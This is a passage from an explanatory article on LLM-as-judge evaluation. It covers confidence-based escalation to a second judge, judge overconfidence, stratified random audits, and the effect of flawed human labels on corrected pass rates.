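Over the first two tests together, the combination sent 31% of pairs to GPT-6 and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. The savings were much smaller on JudgeBench and in the live test, where JEV was far less accurate than GPT-6 and had to send it most of the pairs.

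In the first two tests, JEV didn't pass on the roughly 1,100 pairs it was confident about, and it got about 22 of them (2%) wrong. Those made up about 15% of its errors. But in a separate test where the worse answer was more elaborately written, almost 8% of its confident verdicts were wrong.

The second judge can also repeat the first one's mistakes. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 also misjudged 15 of the 75 cases that JEV got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the same approach cut costs by more than half on seven sets of rubric judgments, but that correcting JEV's errors would require a second judge that makes different errors.

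An agent judge, which gathers its own evidence, is a natural candidate for the second judge. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 13 percentage points on code, where an agent could run the program instead of reading it. Li and colleagues didn't test an agent or a person as the second judge, so their savings apply only to escalation from one model to another.

### Why a confident judge can be wrong

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' confidence significantly exceeded their actual accuracy. This alone wouldn't matter much, because a developer could raise the confidence threshold below which cases go to a human. But escalation fails when the judge is no less confident about the cases it gets wrong than about those it gets right.

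*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) describes an extreme case in which sending a model's least confident predictions to an expert would have worked no better than choosing at random. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice, predicted how often each side would come up, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the description said nothing about the weighting, its confidence averaged 91, perhaps because it assumed the dice were fair. When the description gave strong information, its predictions were almost perfect, but its confidence averaged only 15.

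Li and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary text instead of dice. JEV and two GPT models judged whether general responses contained false claims, without a source to check them against. They were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. No confidence threshold can fix this, so it is safer to send claims about files, databases or sources to an agent judge regardless of the first judge's confidence.

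Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by asking the model for several verdicts, each time showing it different examples of human preferences. If the verdicts differ, confidence is low. This halved GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. But on Chatbot Arena, the five-verdict version cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once. A single verdict with examples cost a third less than GPT-4 and left almost as few cases undecided.

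A judge may also have low confidence either because it can't predict what people would say or because it correctly predicts that they will disagree. Lail argues that expert labels should go to the first kind of case, because more labels can improve the judge's predictions but can't resolve a real difference of opinion. On a set of sentence pairs labeled by 100 people each, this approach removed 83% more error than ranking by overall uncertainty, for the same number of labels. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far worked about as well.

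### Checking a random sample too

If people review only the uncertain cases, they will miss the judge's confident errors. Suppose the judge in the worked example is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs. People review all 2,000, and their corrections lower the number of passes by 500, so the pass rate falls from 70% to 65%. They then check a random 200 of the other 8,000 and find that the judge's pass rate in this sample is 5 percentage points too high. Across the 8,000, that would be about 400 too many passes, so the best estimate of the overall pass rate is 61%.

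Each group of cases needs its own correction, weighted by the group's size. The judge's pass rate was 25 points too high on the 2,000 uncertain cases, but it would be wrong to subtract 25 points from the overall pass rate of 70% and report 45%.

A model's stated confidence is still useful for planning the random check. Choi and colleagues simulated an audit of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, of which 80.5% were correct. They divided the answers into bands by stated confidence and drew a random sample from each. When they split 200 labels in proportion to band size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. When they gave every band the same number of labels, the typical error was 4.6 points, because one band held most of the answers and got too few labels.

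The check is also useful after deployment. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges monitoring AI agents that handle customer transactions, argues that developers should use the judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality figures they report, instead of just publishing the miss rate alongside them.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human verdict as correct. If people are wrong, the correction moves the model's pass rate toward their mistaken rate, and adding more model verdicts only narrows the interval around that wrong value. Even random mistakes don't cancel out. If 90% of outputs are good and people misjudge one in ten at random, they will pass 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

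Reviewers' mistakes are especially harmful when they are copied from the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that models appear significantly more accurate when tested against labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example saw the model's verdicts and switched to them in half the cases where they disagreed. The corrected rate would be 65.5% instead of 61%, and the standard error would fall from 2.7 to 2.0 points. The estimate would look more precise, but its 95% interval would no longer include 61%. Reviewers should therefore give their verdicts before they see the model's.

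Wrong labels can also change which judge looks better. On 240 answers from a benchmark of false claims, JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 made 32 according to the supplied labels. A member of Li's team then re-examined the disputed answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. With the corrected labels, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4. The team reviewed few of the answers where both judges matched the supplied label, so some wrong labels that both judges agreed with probably remain.

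A developer who doubts the human labels can apply the correction a second time. For example, more experienced experts could review a random 50 of the 200 labeled outputs, and the developer could then correct the human pass rate by the average difference between their verdicts and the first reviewers'. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit holds for any imperfect judge, including a person. If the first reviewers are no more accurate than the model they are evaluating, their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. When competent people disagree because several verdicts are reasonable, more expert labels won't produce a single true pass rate, and the developer has to decide whose verdict the estimate should represent.
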